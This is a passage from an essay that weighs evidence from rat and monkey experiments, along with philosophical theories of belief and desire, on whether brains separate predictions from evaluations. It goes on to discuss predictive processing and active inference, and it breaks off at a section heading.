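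The brain signals that produce the reversal are less clear. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and the sodium shortage together raised a marker of neural activity most in the nucleus accumbens. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reported that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite. The region's activity may therefore matter even if dopamine there is not essential.

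### When an animal has to learn what it needs

Animals don't always adjust to a new need so quickly. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes (2024) compares the salt result with experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which rats seemed not to know that a drink would be especially good when they were thirsty.

In those experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although a planner that knew sugar water relieves thirst would have favoured the lever. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before they ever saw the lever pressed it much more. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*: an animal must experience an outcome in a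 given state before the outcome's worth in that state affects what it does to get it.

Illness can work in the same way. In a 1991 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson, rats that had become ill after drinking sugar solution pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again before the test. Byrnes retells Dickinson's story of a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he neared the stalls, and he gagged when he put some watermelon in his mouth.

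Dickinson's plan made sense given how much he thought he would value watermelon, but that evaluation was out of date. If incentive learning is typical of goal-directed action, the planning system has evaluations separate from its predictions, as premise 2 says, but they are memories of how good things were. They can become outdated much as cached values do, except that they are attached to outcomes instead of actions. If a rat had never drunk sugar water while thirsty, a scientist who read its planning system when it was thirsty would not learn how much it would enjoy the sugar water.

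The two experiments differ in more than whether they used salt or sugar water. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, which Byrnes describes in simplified form, some rats had to press a lever for salt water and got plain water free, while for others it was the reverse. When the experimenters then made the rats short of sodium for the first time and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. Rats that had tasted more salt in that cage pressed more, but it made no difference whether pressing had ever produced salt. Needing sodium seems to have made them generally eager in a place they associated with salt, without making them favour the action that had produced it.

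A change in hunger can also affect the action closest to the food at once, but not an action a few steps earlier. Balleine reported in 1992 that rats trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get it. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. Past experience can also be easy to miss. Rats working for weak sugar water adjusted to thirst immediately, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

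### Whether neurons represent value

To choose between a drink and a rest, the brain has to compare quite different things, and it may do this by putting them on a common scale. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported evidence for such a scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey takes three drops of juice B as often as one drop of juice A, an experimenter can infer that a drop of A is worth three times as much to it as a drop of B. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices offered. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so they would respond about equally to one drop of A and three of B. The activity didn't depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to choose.

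Those neurons look like the separate evaluations that premise 2 needs, but Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not, by default, represent economic value or use it to choose. Economists infer values from choices, so values can describe a monkey's choices well even if its brain never computed them. Neurons that seem to track value might instead be tracking something correlated with it, such as how much attention an option attracts. People can also choose by rules that don't give each option a total value. Harold, for example, might pick the food truck with the shorter queue and compare the menus only if the queues are equal.

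Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that animals learn a policy directly. Such a learner stores how strongly it leans towards each action, and it leans more strongly towards an action after being rewarded for it. Suppose turning left is rewarded 70 per cent of the time and turning right 10 per cent. A learner with cached values ends up storing values near 0.7 and 0.1. A policy learner keeps leaning further left until it nearly always goes left. If the chances were 90 and 80 per cent, it could eventually lean left just as strongly, so its leanings would not show how much better left was, or whether either option was any good.

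The policy learner differs from a value-free habit because it needs reward to learn. Hayden and Niv can therefore accept that the brain has reward signals and still deny that it looks up the worth of each option when it chooses.

Interfering with the supposed value neurons changes choices, so their signals are unlikely to be mere by-products. In 2020 Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices. Weak stimulation biased choices as if it had raised the value of particular offers, and strong stimulation made choices more erratic. However, stimulation might also make an option more noticeable without making it more valuable.

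Devaluation is also hard to explain with learned policies alone. A rat that presses less for a food it now dislikes hasn't had a chance to learn a new policy, so it must be using some information about the food. This shows that the brain can evaluate a particular outcome when it needs to, but not that it has a single scale for all outcomes. If people often compare options one feature at a time and never add the features up, their evaluations might be separate from their world model without forming one reward function that someone could recover.

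Newer work shows that dopamine can create signals that look like values. In the preprint *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) trained mice to turn a wheel left or right. One direction produced a sound 70 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the odds switched without warning. After the sound, a mouse could lick a spout to trigger a one-second burst of activity in its own dopamine neurons. The mice got no food or drink, but they kept adjusting their choices to the odds.

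The researchers recorded 5,109 neurons across the striatum and found that the activity of about 20 per cent followed the estimated value of an action. These neurons were most common in the middle of the upper striatum (27 per cent) and least common in the nucleus accumbens (14 per cent). This was surprising because the nucleus accumbens is the main target of the dopamine neurons they stimulated.

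The experiment supports a causal link from dopamine to these signals, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Hayden and Niv. Models that learn values and models that learn policies explained the mice's choices about equally well and gave similar trial-by-trial estimates. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues used a value model for convenience, so a neuron that seems to track value might instead track how strongly the mouse leans towards an action.

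They also found that the mice were working for the sound, not the stimulation itself. They concluded that dopamine had made the sound valuable, and that the sound in turn had made turning the wheel valuable. An animal can thus come to value a signal that something is coming, which makes it harder to tell from brain activity what the animal ultimately wants.

### Byrnes's account

Byrnes has an account of the brain that explains why some evaluations change at once and others need experience. He studies motivation in order to learn how people might control the motives of future AI systems that resemble brains. The account is one researcher's synthesis, not a consensus among neuroscientists, and he was still revising parts of it in 2026. In outline, a decision works like this:

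1. The cortex, which contains a learned world model, produces a thought such as "I'll press the lever and then drink".
2. Learned predictors, mainly in the striatum and nearby areas, assess the thought. A large one guesses how good it is overall. Hundreds of small ones predict particular bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick.
3. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with information about the body and decide how good the thought is. If it is good, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is bad, the cortex drops it and tries another.

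The innate circuits often use the overall guess unchanged, but they can override it. Byrnes thinks this happened in the salt experiment. The lever caused a small predictor to signal that salt was coming, as it always had. In a rat short of sodium, the innate circuits responded to that signal by assigning a positive value, although the overall guess, based on past experience, was that the outcome would be bad.

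He suggests that the small predictors did not respond in the thirsty rats because the lever was too many steps from the drink. The overall guess extends further ahead, but it reflects what a drink is worth to a thirsty rat only after experience. This would also explain why the rats adjusted at the flap before they adjusted at the lever.

In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt sick at the idea of eating it, so in people some bodily predictions must reach further ahead than Byrnes had suggested. He still thinks the overall guess reaches furthest.

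Byrnes describes the brain as model-based in a very broad sense. He counts even a habit such as nail-biting as the work of the world model, because the thought of doing it comes from the cortex. But the planning hypothesis requires more than that. In his example, someone who has often walked to a shelf for sweets may find the walk itself appealing and set off without thinking of the sweets. In reinforcement learning terms, she is acting on a cached value, even if her cortex is modelling the walk.

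The account is more useful for distinguishing what rewards people from what they want. In an earlier post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a planner with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the planner expects something to be worth 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers her desire for whatever she was thinking about at the time. It doesn't understand what she wants or why the reward was low. The planner can't look up the rules that produce rewards, and learns about them only from the rewards she gets.

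She therefore comes to want things in the world that have gone along with reward, but not necessarily reward itself. For example, a child learns that sweets are rewarding and comes to want them. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain also go along with that reward. But she already expects the reward when she eats sweets, so the demon has no error left to correct, and she doesn't automatically start to want the signals.

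A commenter asked Muehlhauser where the model-based system's final goals come from. On Byrnes's account, innate circuits supply the rewards that train those goals. Someone who read those circuits would learn what shaped a person's desires, but not the desires themselves.

This account partly supports premise 2 and partly undermines it. The innate circuits are separate from the world model, but the rewards they give depend on it, because the circuits respond partly to the learned predictors' outputs. A person's desires are also defined in terms of concepts in her world model, so a scientist would have to work out what those concepts mean before inferring what the person wants. And because the demon uses crude rules, the desires may be inconsistent. Getting up at six might appeal to a person when she thinks of it as an early start but not when she thinks of it as leaving a warm bed. A reward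 function gives an outcome the same number however the person thinks of it, so on this account a person may not have a reward function.

Byrnes admits in the 2024 post that his framework allows several explanations of the same result, and he doesn't try to prove that it beats its rivals. For example, the salt-starved rats might once have been slightly short of salt and eaten feed that tasted a little salty, in which case they could have generalised from that experience. A framework this flexible gains little support from results that Byrnes already knew about. But experimenters could test his preferred explanation, which implies that the lever should lose much of its sudden appeal if rats had learned that the salt came only after a delay and a walk across the cage.

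## Beliefs, desires and whether the distinction needs a mechanism

If neuroscientists found two stores in Harold's brain, one with predictions about where food trucks park and one with evaluations of lunches, they would still have to show that these stores are his beliefs and desires, as premise 3 claims. Whether they are depends partly on the brain and partly on what beliefs and desires are, which philosophers dispute. Some think beliefs and desires must be separate things in the head. Others think a person can have both even if her brain doesn't store them separately.

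### Direction of fit

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could contain exactly the same words. But if the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word corrects it. Beliefs are like the detective's list, because a person should change them to match the world. Desires are like the shopping list, because a person tries to make the world match them. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*.

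Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, replaced the metaphor with a claim about what each state tends to do. A belief that something is so tends to go away when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it to be so tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to make it so. When Harold sees an empty north lot, he stops believing that the truck is there, but he still wants Lebanese food and starts looking elsewhere. Smith used this to defend the view, named after David Hume, that whatever moves someone to act must include a desire, because being moved means having a goal, and a goal is something the person tries to make the world fit.

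These tendencies have exceptions. Someone who knows a visual illusion can see one line as longer than another and still believe that they are equal. A runner who sees a rival cross the finishing line may stop wanting to win. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) starts from a standard objection to Smith's analysis and argues that the difference is normative, meaning that it concerns what ought to happen. This account works well for beliefs, since a false belief is mistaken even if nothing would shake it. It is less natural for desires, because few people would say that the world ought to match someone's wish for a cruel revenge. The normative account would also make premise 3 harder to test, because experiments on the brain can show what a brain state tends to do but not what ought to happen.

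Whichever version is right, beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Harold's belief about the north lot wouldn't take him there if he weren't hungry. So to count as a belief, a brain state must both carry information and combine with desires to produce action.

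### Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this joint role into two criteria for animals. An experimenter must show that both are met to say that a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food. The belief criterion requires the pressing to depend on what the rat knows about the link between pressing and food, which experimenters test with contingency degradation. The desire criterion requires the pressing to depend on how good the food now is to the rat, which they test with outcome devaluation.

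Heyes and Dickinson made the standard strict on purpose. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they point out that even sunflowers turning towards the light seem to invite explanation by beliefs and desires. They argue that nobody can credibly claim that such states are real until researchers can say when such an explanation would be wrong.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had argued that the chicks that chased receding food might still have believed that approaching it works, since they got the food about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the case of a pigeon whose every peck at a light cancelled the food that the light signalled. As the pigeon pecked, the light stopped being a sign of food and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon had stopped, food followed the light again and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

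A belief that pecking brings food can't explain this. The pigeon started pecking again after a run of trials in which it was fed without pecking, and those trials should have weakened the belief most. Its pecking makes sense as a response to a sign of food.

Heyes and Dickinson accept that failing a test isn't conclusive, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, thirsty rats may seem not to want sugar water when they have just never drunk it while thirsty. But Heyes and Dickinson deny that an action is rational just because evolution made it useful. A well-adapted reflex looks sensible wherever it normally occurs, so experimenters have to put the animal in a situation where reflex and reason would lead to different actions.

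### From the criteria to the planning hypothesis

The criteria correspond closely to the formula for Harold's lunch. Changing what an action leads to changes P, and changing how good the outcome is changes R. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* similarly defines goal-directed action as the integration of causal knowledge with the value of the outcome. It adds that a psychiatric patient's problem could lie in the causal knowledge, the value, or their integration. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, explicitly makes the identification in premise 3. In his simplified model of planning, the causal model of the world is a person's beliefs and the values of outcomes are her desires.

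But an animal can meet both criteria without planning, for example by using a successor representation. Even a rat with only cached values would eventually press less if pressing began to make it lose food, since each loss would lower the stored value of pressing. In addition to a change in behaviour, *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* therefore requires the agent to select its actions using internally generated representations of the outcomes it desires.

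A more serious problem is that many ordinary desires are not in R. At noon Harold wants to get to the north lot. By Smith's test this is a desire, since it persists when he notices that he isn't there yet and makes him walk. But R has numbers only for lunches. His desire to reach the lot corresponds to the 9, which his brain computed from P and R. If Grace tells him that the truck has moved, he no longer wants to go there, although his tastes haven't changed. Wanting a train ticket or a promotion usually depends on beliefs in the same way, at least partly.

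A defender of premise 3 can reasonably restrict the reward function to what a person wants for its own sake, but the premise then depends on how the brain separates ends from means. On Byrnes's account, the innate circuits that supply reward don't contain a person's desires, and what she has learned to want for its own sake may have started as a means to something else.

### Beliefs and desires as inner causes

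The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have a sentence-like representation of it stored in the brain so that it works as a belief, and that to desire something is to have one that works as a desire. On this inner-cause view, Harold's belief that the truck is in the north lot is a particular item in his head that helps cause his walk.

In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon spelled out what this requires. Each belief or desire must have a meaning, be separable from the others, and be able to cause an action while the others do nothing. In their example, Alice goes to her office. She wants to send e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both there. People ordinarily assume that one of these reasons could have caused her to go while the other played no part.

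They compared this with a small neural network they had trained to judge simple sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. Every piece of the network's knowledge was spread over the same connections, so it made no sense to ask which piece had produced a particular answer. They argued that if human memory works in the same way, people have no beliefs of the kind everyone takes for granted.

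Even if the planning hypothesis were completely right, it would give Ramsey, Stich and Garon only part of what they ask for. It puts predictions in one place and evaluations in another, which seems to support the inner-cause view, but it doesn't separate one prediction from another. The world model could be a network like the one they built, in which predictions aren't stored separately, with a separate reward function beside it. The formula also doesn't show which of Alice's reasons she acted on. If sending the e-mail is worth 3 to her, the conversation 2 and staying at home 1, then going to the office is worth 5 and she goes. Either reason would have been enough alone, and the total includes both.

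If the hypothesis were false, the inner-cause view would be weakened more than its rivals. A brain that stored only cached values would contain no item about the truck and none about lunch, so it would have nothing that Fodor could call Harold's belief or his desire.

### Beliefs and desires as roles

David Lewis compared ordinary talk about the mind to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired and describes what each of them did. His listeners can follow the whole story before they learn that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Similarly, common sense describes how perception leads to beliefs and how beliefs combine with desires to produce action. A person's beliefs and desires are whatever states play these roles, and quite different states could play them in an octopus.

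On this role view, the planning hypothesis is one proposal about which brain states fill the roles of belief and desire. A world model and a reward function would fill them well. A successor representation with a separate reward function would fill them nearly as well, although it fails in the case of the rat in the maze with swapped rooms. Lewis thought that states still count as beliefs and desires if they come close enough to filling the roles. He later suggested that a person's beliefs may be more like a map than a list of sentences. If so, the brain doesn't need a separate item for each belief, which fits a world model.

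Even on the role view, neuroscientists could find evidence that beliefs and desires don't exist. If nothing in the brain came near to filling their roles, Lewis would have to agree that there were no such states. But showing this would take much more than failing to find two separate stores.

The roles may also leave out some of what people mean by desire. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, suggests that researchers use desires, needs and motives to explain why people act differently in the same situation. If that is all a desire has to explain, many brain states could count as desires, including some that nobody would call a desire, such as tiredness.

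### Beliefs and desires as interpretations

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett explained beliefs and desires in terms of how an observer interprets behaviour. For Davidson, a person's beliefs and desires are those that make the best overall sense of what she says and does, assuming she is mostly reasonable. For Dennett, anything has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, however it works inside.

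Dennett's example was a chess program that the designer of a rival program criticized because it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is true, and it is useful to an opponent, who can set traps for the queen. But the tendency results from many other instructions working together, and no part of the program contains that thought or anything like it.

Davidson disagreed with Dennett about causes. He noted that someone can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason, and he concluded that the real reason is the one that caused the action. But he did not expect the cause to look like a belief or a desire when described in neuroscientific terms. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, avoids the issue by arguing that generalisations about beliefs and desires can explain behaviour whether or not they are causal.

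On the interpretation view, the algorithm hardly matters. Harold would believe and want the same things whether he planned or relied on a huge store of good habits, as long as he behaved the same way across enough situations. The obvious problem is that a thermostat then seems to believe that the room is cold. Dennett accepted this for a very minimal sort of belief. Heyes and Dickinson can accept much less of it, because for them it matters whether the rationality is in the animal's own psychology.

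### A cigarette after quitting

The views differ most over actions that a person wouldn't defend. Suppose a smoker decides on Sunday to quit. On Monday morning she sits down with a coffee, and her hand goes to the packet on her desk before she thinks about it. Did she want a cigarette?

On the inner-cause view, the answer depends on what moved her hand. If a value-free habit or a cached value moved it, she wasn't acting on a desire. Her wish to quit was still there but had no effect at that moment. If the smell of coffee instead made her picture a cigarette and find it attractive, she was acting on a desire. Two smokers could make the same movement, one with the desire and one without it, and only a study of their brains would tell them apart.

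On the role view, whether a state is a desire depends on what else it would lead someone to do. Someone who wants a cigarette looks in her coat or asks a colleague if the packet is empty, and ignores a packet she knows contains dummy cigarettes. If this smoker reaches for a packet that she herself emptied an hour ago, the state that moves her hand plays very little of a desire's role. Heyes and Dickinson's tests check for much the same things. Some cases will be borderline, such as a smoker who would look in her coat for a cigarette but wouldn't cross the street for one.

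On the interpretation view, reaching for one cigarette is weak evidence of what she wants compared with the rest of her behaviour. If she has thrown away her lighters and told her friends that she is quitting, the best interpretation is that she wants to quit and slipped. If she is smoking twenty a day by Friday, that interpretation becomes harder to defend. The interpretation view gives more weight to how often she smokes than the inner-cause view does, and it risks mistaking a strong habit for a strong desire.

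Cushman describes a case that is awkward for all of them. A person may seek cocaine out of habit and yet plan carefully how to get it. Similarly, habit might set the smoker's goal, and she might then look up which shops are open and take the right bus. She easily meets the criterion for belief. She meets the one for desire only if she would stop making the trip if cigarettes lost their appeal, which nobody can tell from the bus ride. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes a standard distinction between responses, which associations explain, and purposive actions, which need an explanation in terms of reasons. The trip to the shop needs both kinds of explanation, so an observer who filtered out habits by looking for actions with no sign of planning would miss it.

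### Cached values and "besires"

Cached values raise a different difficulty, because a single number seems to serve as both a belief and a desire. Some philosophers think moral judgements also combine the two. If someone judges that she ought to help a stranger, her judgement seems to be a belief, since she could be wrong, but it also seems to move her to help. These philosophers conclude that the judgement is one state with both directions of fit, which is called a *besire*.

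Smith's definitions seem to rule out besires, because the same state can't both disappear and survive when the person perceives that something isn't so. But the two halves of a besire could be about different things. A person's besire could be belief-like about whether helping is right and desire-like about whether she helps. The better argument against besires is that a person can have one half without the other. Someone in a deep depression may still judge that she ought to help but feel no pull to do it, which suggests that the judgment and the desire were separate states all along.

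The rat's stored 8.8 for turning left looks like a besire. Experience corrects it when the food is worse than expected, as the world should correct a belief. It also makes the rat turn left, as a desire would. The belief-like and desire-like roles can't be separated, because the same number fills both.

But the comparison fails in several ways. A besire has a definite content, which the person can put into words and reason with. The 8.8 isn't about cheese or water, so a rat with the opposite tastes and the opposite expectations can have the same number. It is also a poor belief, because it stays at 8.8 after the rat has learned that the cheese is poisonous. It is a poor desire too, because if the experimenter blocked the left turn, a rat that wanted cheese would look for another route, but a high value for turning left gives it no reason to do so.

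Ruth Millikan's idea of a "pushmi-pullyu" representation fits a cached value somewhat better. Her examples include a hen's food call, which both indicates that there is food and brings the chicks to it. Millikan thought such representations are simpler than beliefs and desires, and that an animal needs separate beliefs and desires before it can work out new means to its ends. But the hen's call is still about food, whereas a cached value isn't about any particular outcome.

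Cached values therefore give little support to philosophers who believe in besires. They also don't show that Hume's followers are wrong to separate belief from desire, since the rat's tastes still exist in the reward signal that trained the cached value. They do bear on premise 3, because some actions may come from states that are neither beliefs nor desires, and an observer who attributes every action to a belief and a desire will then sometimes be wrong.

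### Explanations that people make up afterwards

If someone asks the smoker why she reached for the packet, she will probably have an answer, such as that she felt tense and thought a cigarette would calm her. Cushman calls this *rationalization*. A person acts, then comes up with beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopts them.

Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, not because of any belief about heights. If the infant treats the movement as something done for a reason, the infant may come to believe that heights are dangerous, which is true. Cushman calls the invented reason a "useful fiction". Evolution shaped instincts, reward shaped habits and culture shaped norms, so instincts, habits and norms all contain information that a planner could use if it were in the form of beliefs and desires. In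 Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A mother who follows the taboo without knowing why might conclude that the seafood is dangerous and keep it away from her baby too.

It is less obvious what a habit could add to planning, because both learn from the same rewards. Cushman argues that habits can supply useful subgoals. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving might explain that she was trying to win the point while her opponent was off balance. She can then pursue that goal deliberately in situations that don't trigger the habit.

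If this is right, asking people what they want can change the answer. The smoker's belief that cigarettes calm her did not cause her to reach for one on Monday, but once she has adopted it, she might go to the shop on Tuesday because of it. An observer who asked her on Monday would record a false explanation of what she had done, but it might still predict what she did next.

The evidence that people really change their desires in this way is modest. In one standard experiment, people choose between two things they like about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they rate the one they chose more highly and are more likely to choose it again. In 2010, Sharot and colleagues tricked participants into thinking they had made an unconscious choice between two holiday destinations, and found that their preferences shifted towards the one they had supposedly chosen. But Stafford (2020),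 in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, calculates that the largest shift in that study was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1 per cent. He finds shifts of 11 and 13 per cent in two classic experiments from the 1950s.

Stafford also questions a famous study in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the right but gave other reasons. This might show that they invented their reasons, but a shopper who has to say which of four identical pairs is best might reasonably give a weak answer to a strange question.

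Cushman replies that his theory predicts small effects in these experiments. If the experimenter secretly assigned the holiday at random, the supposed choice contains no information about the participant's tastes, so a sensible person would learn little from it. Someone in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece and can't say why has much more to learn. This is a fair defence, but his main claim still has little direct support, and he agrees that future experiments have to show how often useful rationalization happens. Several commentators thought that most rationalization is self-serving, as when people justify a bias in hiring. Cushman accepts that this kind exists and usually makes reasoning worse. An observer therefore can't assume that a stated desire captures what is useful in a habit, because it may only make the person look better.

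Other commentators doubted that the reasons are invented. Berthelette and Kalbach argued that a standing belief and desire best explain a habit that works well. Cushman answered that this is true of habits that began as plans, but that people also form habits directly from reward, without using a causal model. A group that included Dennett asked whether people have beliefs and desires in Cushman's sense even when they seem to be reasoning. Cushman replied that a thermostat changes the temperature without computing any consequences, whereas a person who adjusts a thermostat often does compute them.

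That reply shows that people sometimes plan. Some of the evidence Cushman cites comes from the two-step task, but the case for planning doesn't depend on that task alone. But the reply doesn't show that only planning involves real beliefs and desires, which Cushman has to assume when he calls other beliefs and desires fictions. On the interpretation view, a person with a reliable and sensible habit may already have the belief, and her explanation only puts it into words.

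People's own sense that they have beliefs and desires doesn't settle this either. *Why Do I Think I Have Values?*, a forum post, suggests that humans evolved to predict rivals by treating them as efficient pursuers of their goals, because overestimating a rival is less dangerous than underestimating one, and that they then apply the same method to themselves. The post offers no experiments, and one commenter objected that he finds in himself only a fuzzy list of wishes with shifting priorities. Still, the division between beliefs and desires may seem obvious to people because of how they explain behaviour, whatever produces that behaviour.

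### How premise 3 fares

If the brain stored predictions and evaluations separately, that would support the distinction between belief and desire. The inner-cause view requires something like this separation, but the role view and the interpretation view don't. Failing to find two stores in the brain would therefore not show that people lack beliefs and desires. On balance, neuroscience is less likely to undermine the distinction than to undermine the planning hypothesis.

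This helps the argument about values less than it may seem. According to Premise 3, two particular parts of the brain are a person's beliefs and desires, and reading her desires from her brain requires that stronger claim. If desires are roles, many states may share a role, and a scientist would have to trace what each state does in a wide range of situations. If desires are interpretations, there may be no place in the brain to read them from, and the scientist would have to go back to studying what the person says and does. Premise 3 is most plausible for the things a person wants for their own sake, when she chooses by planning.

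## Theories that turn desires into predictions

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the human brain uses a world model for everything it does but has no separate store of desires. On their view, the brain's basic job is to predict what its senses will register, and what we call a desire is one of these predictions. If they are right, people are thoroughly model-based, but premise 2 is false, because the brain has no evaluations apart from the model.

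According to these theories, known as *predictive processing*, the brain compares the signals it predicted with the signals that arrive, and works to reduce the difference. It can change the prediction, as Harold does when he sees an empty lot and concludes that the truck has moved. Or it can act to make the prediction come true, which theorists call *active inference*. (They also use this term for a mathematical framework that covers both perception and action.) To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the signals it would get from the muscles and joints if the arm were already up. Those signals don't arrive, and reflexes remove the mismatch by lifting the arm.

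The neuroscientist Karl Friston built the framework around a quantity called *free energy*. An agent can't directly calculate how surprising its sensations are, because it would have to know all their hidden causes. But it can calculate free energy, which is never lower than the surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low.

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum) argues that people on both sides of the debate have treated two theories as one. In the first, an agent predicts favourable outcomes and acts to make the predictions true. In the second, the agent compares courses of action by how much it would learn from each and how close each would bring it to the outcomes it prefers.

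### Expecting to be fed

If the brain only tries to make its predictions come true, why would anyone leave a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected ever happens? The first theory's answer is that a person in the room also predicts that her stomach will be full, and this prediction fails as she gets hungry. She could correct the error by going out to eat or by no longer predicting a full stomach. She goes out to eat because her brain gives the prediction high *precision*, meaning that it weights the prediction heavily relative to the evidence against it. In this theory, her desire for food is a prediction of being fed that persists despite her hunger.

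In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press doubt that one state can be both a belief and a desire. According to the theory, someone reaching for a mug has to predict that her hand is already on it, but she also needs to know that her hand is still by her side. Defenders of the theory reply that the brain turns down the signals from her arm until the movement is over. This is hard to reconcile with experiments in which people correct a reach halfway through after an unexpected disturbance, since they must be perceiving where the hand is.

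The problem comes from precision, the weight a prediction gets relative to the evidence. A prediction with enough precision to work as a desire changes too little in response to evidence to work as a belief. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish desires from beliefs, but they deny that this could be true of every level. They also point out that people with addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it.

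The philosopher Colin Klein raised a related problem about learning. A person who predicts "when I'm thirsty, I drink water" has to keep that prediction through a long afternoon of thirst, or she might conclude that she is someone who stays thirsty. But she has to drop it at once if she hears that the water is contaminated. She could add an exception for contaminated water, but she would also need one for everything else that might be wrong with a drink. A planner that keeps its evaluations separate from its predictions only has to learn that this water causes illness, which it already rates as bad.

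Andy Clark, a philosopher who helped popularise predictive processing, thinks such worries are misplaced. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), he describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape the brain's predictions, some of which cause actions. The same kind of state serves as both belief and desire, and how strongly it moves someone depends on its precision, which can change with the situation. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld add in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024) that feelings help set this precision. Hunger, for instance, might give predictions about food more weight before lunch than after.

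This makes the theory more flexible, but it needs an account of what sets the weights. Junker and colleagues warn that if a person can adjust the weights to suit what she cares about, the theory has implicitly reintroduced desire. Feelings may be a better answer, since they don't require a little agent inside the brain to adjust the weights. But a feeling that something is going well or badly looks a lot like an evaluation.

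### Preferences as probabilities

Friston and others introduced the second theory in 2015. Its agent gives each action a score called *expected free energy*, or G, and favours actions with low scores. In its simplest form,

G(*a*) = −Σ P(*o* | *a*) × ln C(*o*) − expected information gain, summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

P is the world model's prediction, as in the formula for Harold's lunch. The expected information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world. C is the *preference distribution*, which gives higher probabilities to outcomes the agent prefers more.

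*Active inference* (2019) turns a utility, or reward, into such a probability by making C(*o*) proportional to exp(*u*(*o*)). If getting food has a utility of 2 and getting none has a utility of 0, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives C = 0.88 for food and 0.12 for no food.

Taking the logarithm undoes the exponential, so here ln C(*o*) is *u*(*o*) minus 2.13. Subtracting the same number from every utility doesn't change which action is best. Apart from the information gain, this agent therefore ranks actions exactly as the planner in the first formula would. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, calls the approach a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory, provided that preferences and utilities match in this way.

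The information gain can make a difference, though. Suppose Harold cares only about whether he eats. The truck is in the north lot with probability 0.9, and if he chooses the truck and it isn't there, he goes hungry. The cafeteria is certain to have food.

| | −Σ P × ln C | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food worth 2: north lot | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Food worth 2: cafeteria | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
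| Food worth 4: north lot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Food worth 4: cafeteria | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

When food is worth 2, Harold slightly favours the north lot, because he will find out whether the truck is there. A planner who cared only about today's lunch would choose the cafeteria. As Gershman notes, an ordinary planner can also value information if it will help with later decisions, but the formula for G rewards learning even if Harold will never need to find the truck again.

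When food is worth 4, C becomes 0.98 for food and 0.02 for no food, and Harold goes to the cafeteria. Doubling every reward here changes how much food matters compared with learning, whereas in the original formula it never changes a choice.

In this example, G also measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones, which is another way to see why he would risk going hungry. A 90 per cent chance of food is very close to the preferred 88 per cent, and certain food is further away. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes the desired distribution as a preferred frequency of outcomes. Taken literally, this would mean that a hungry man wants to go without food 12 per cent of the time, which is presumably false.

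### Whether the preferences are beliefs

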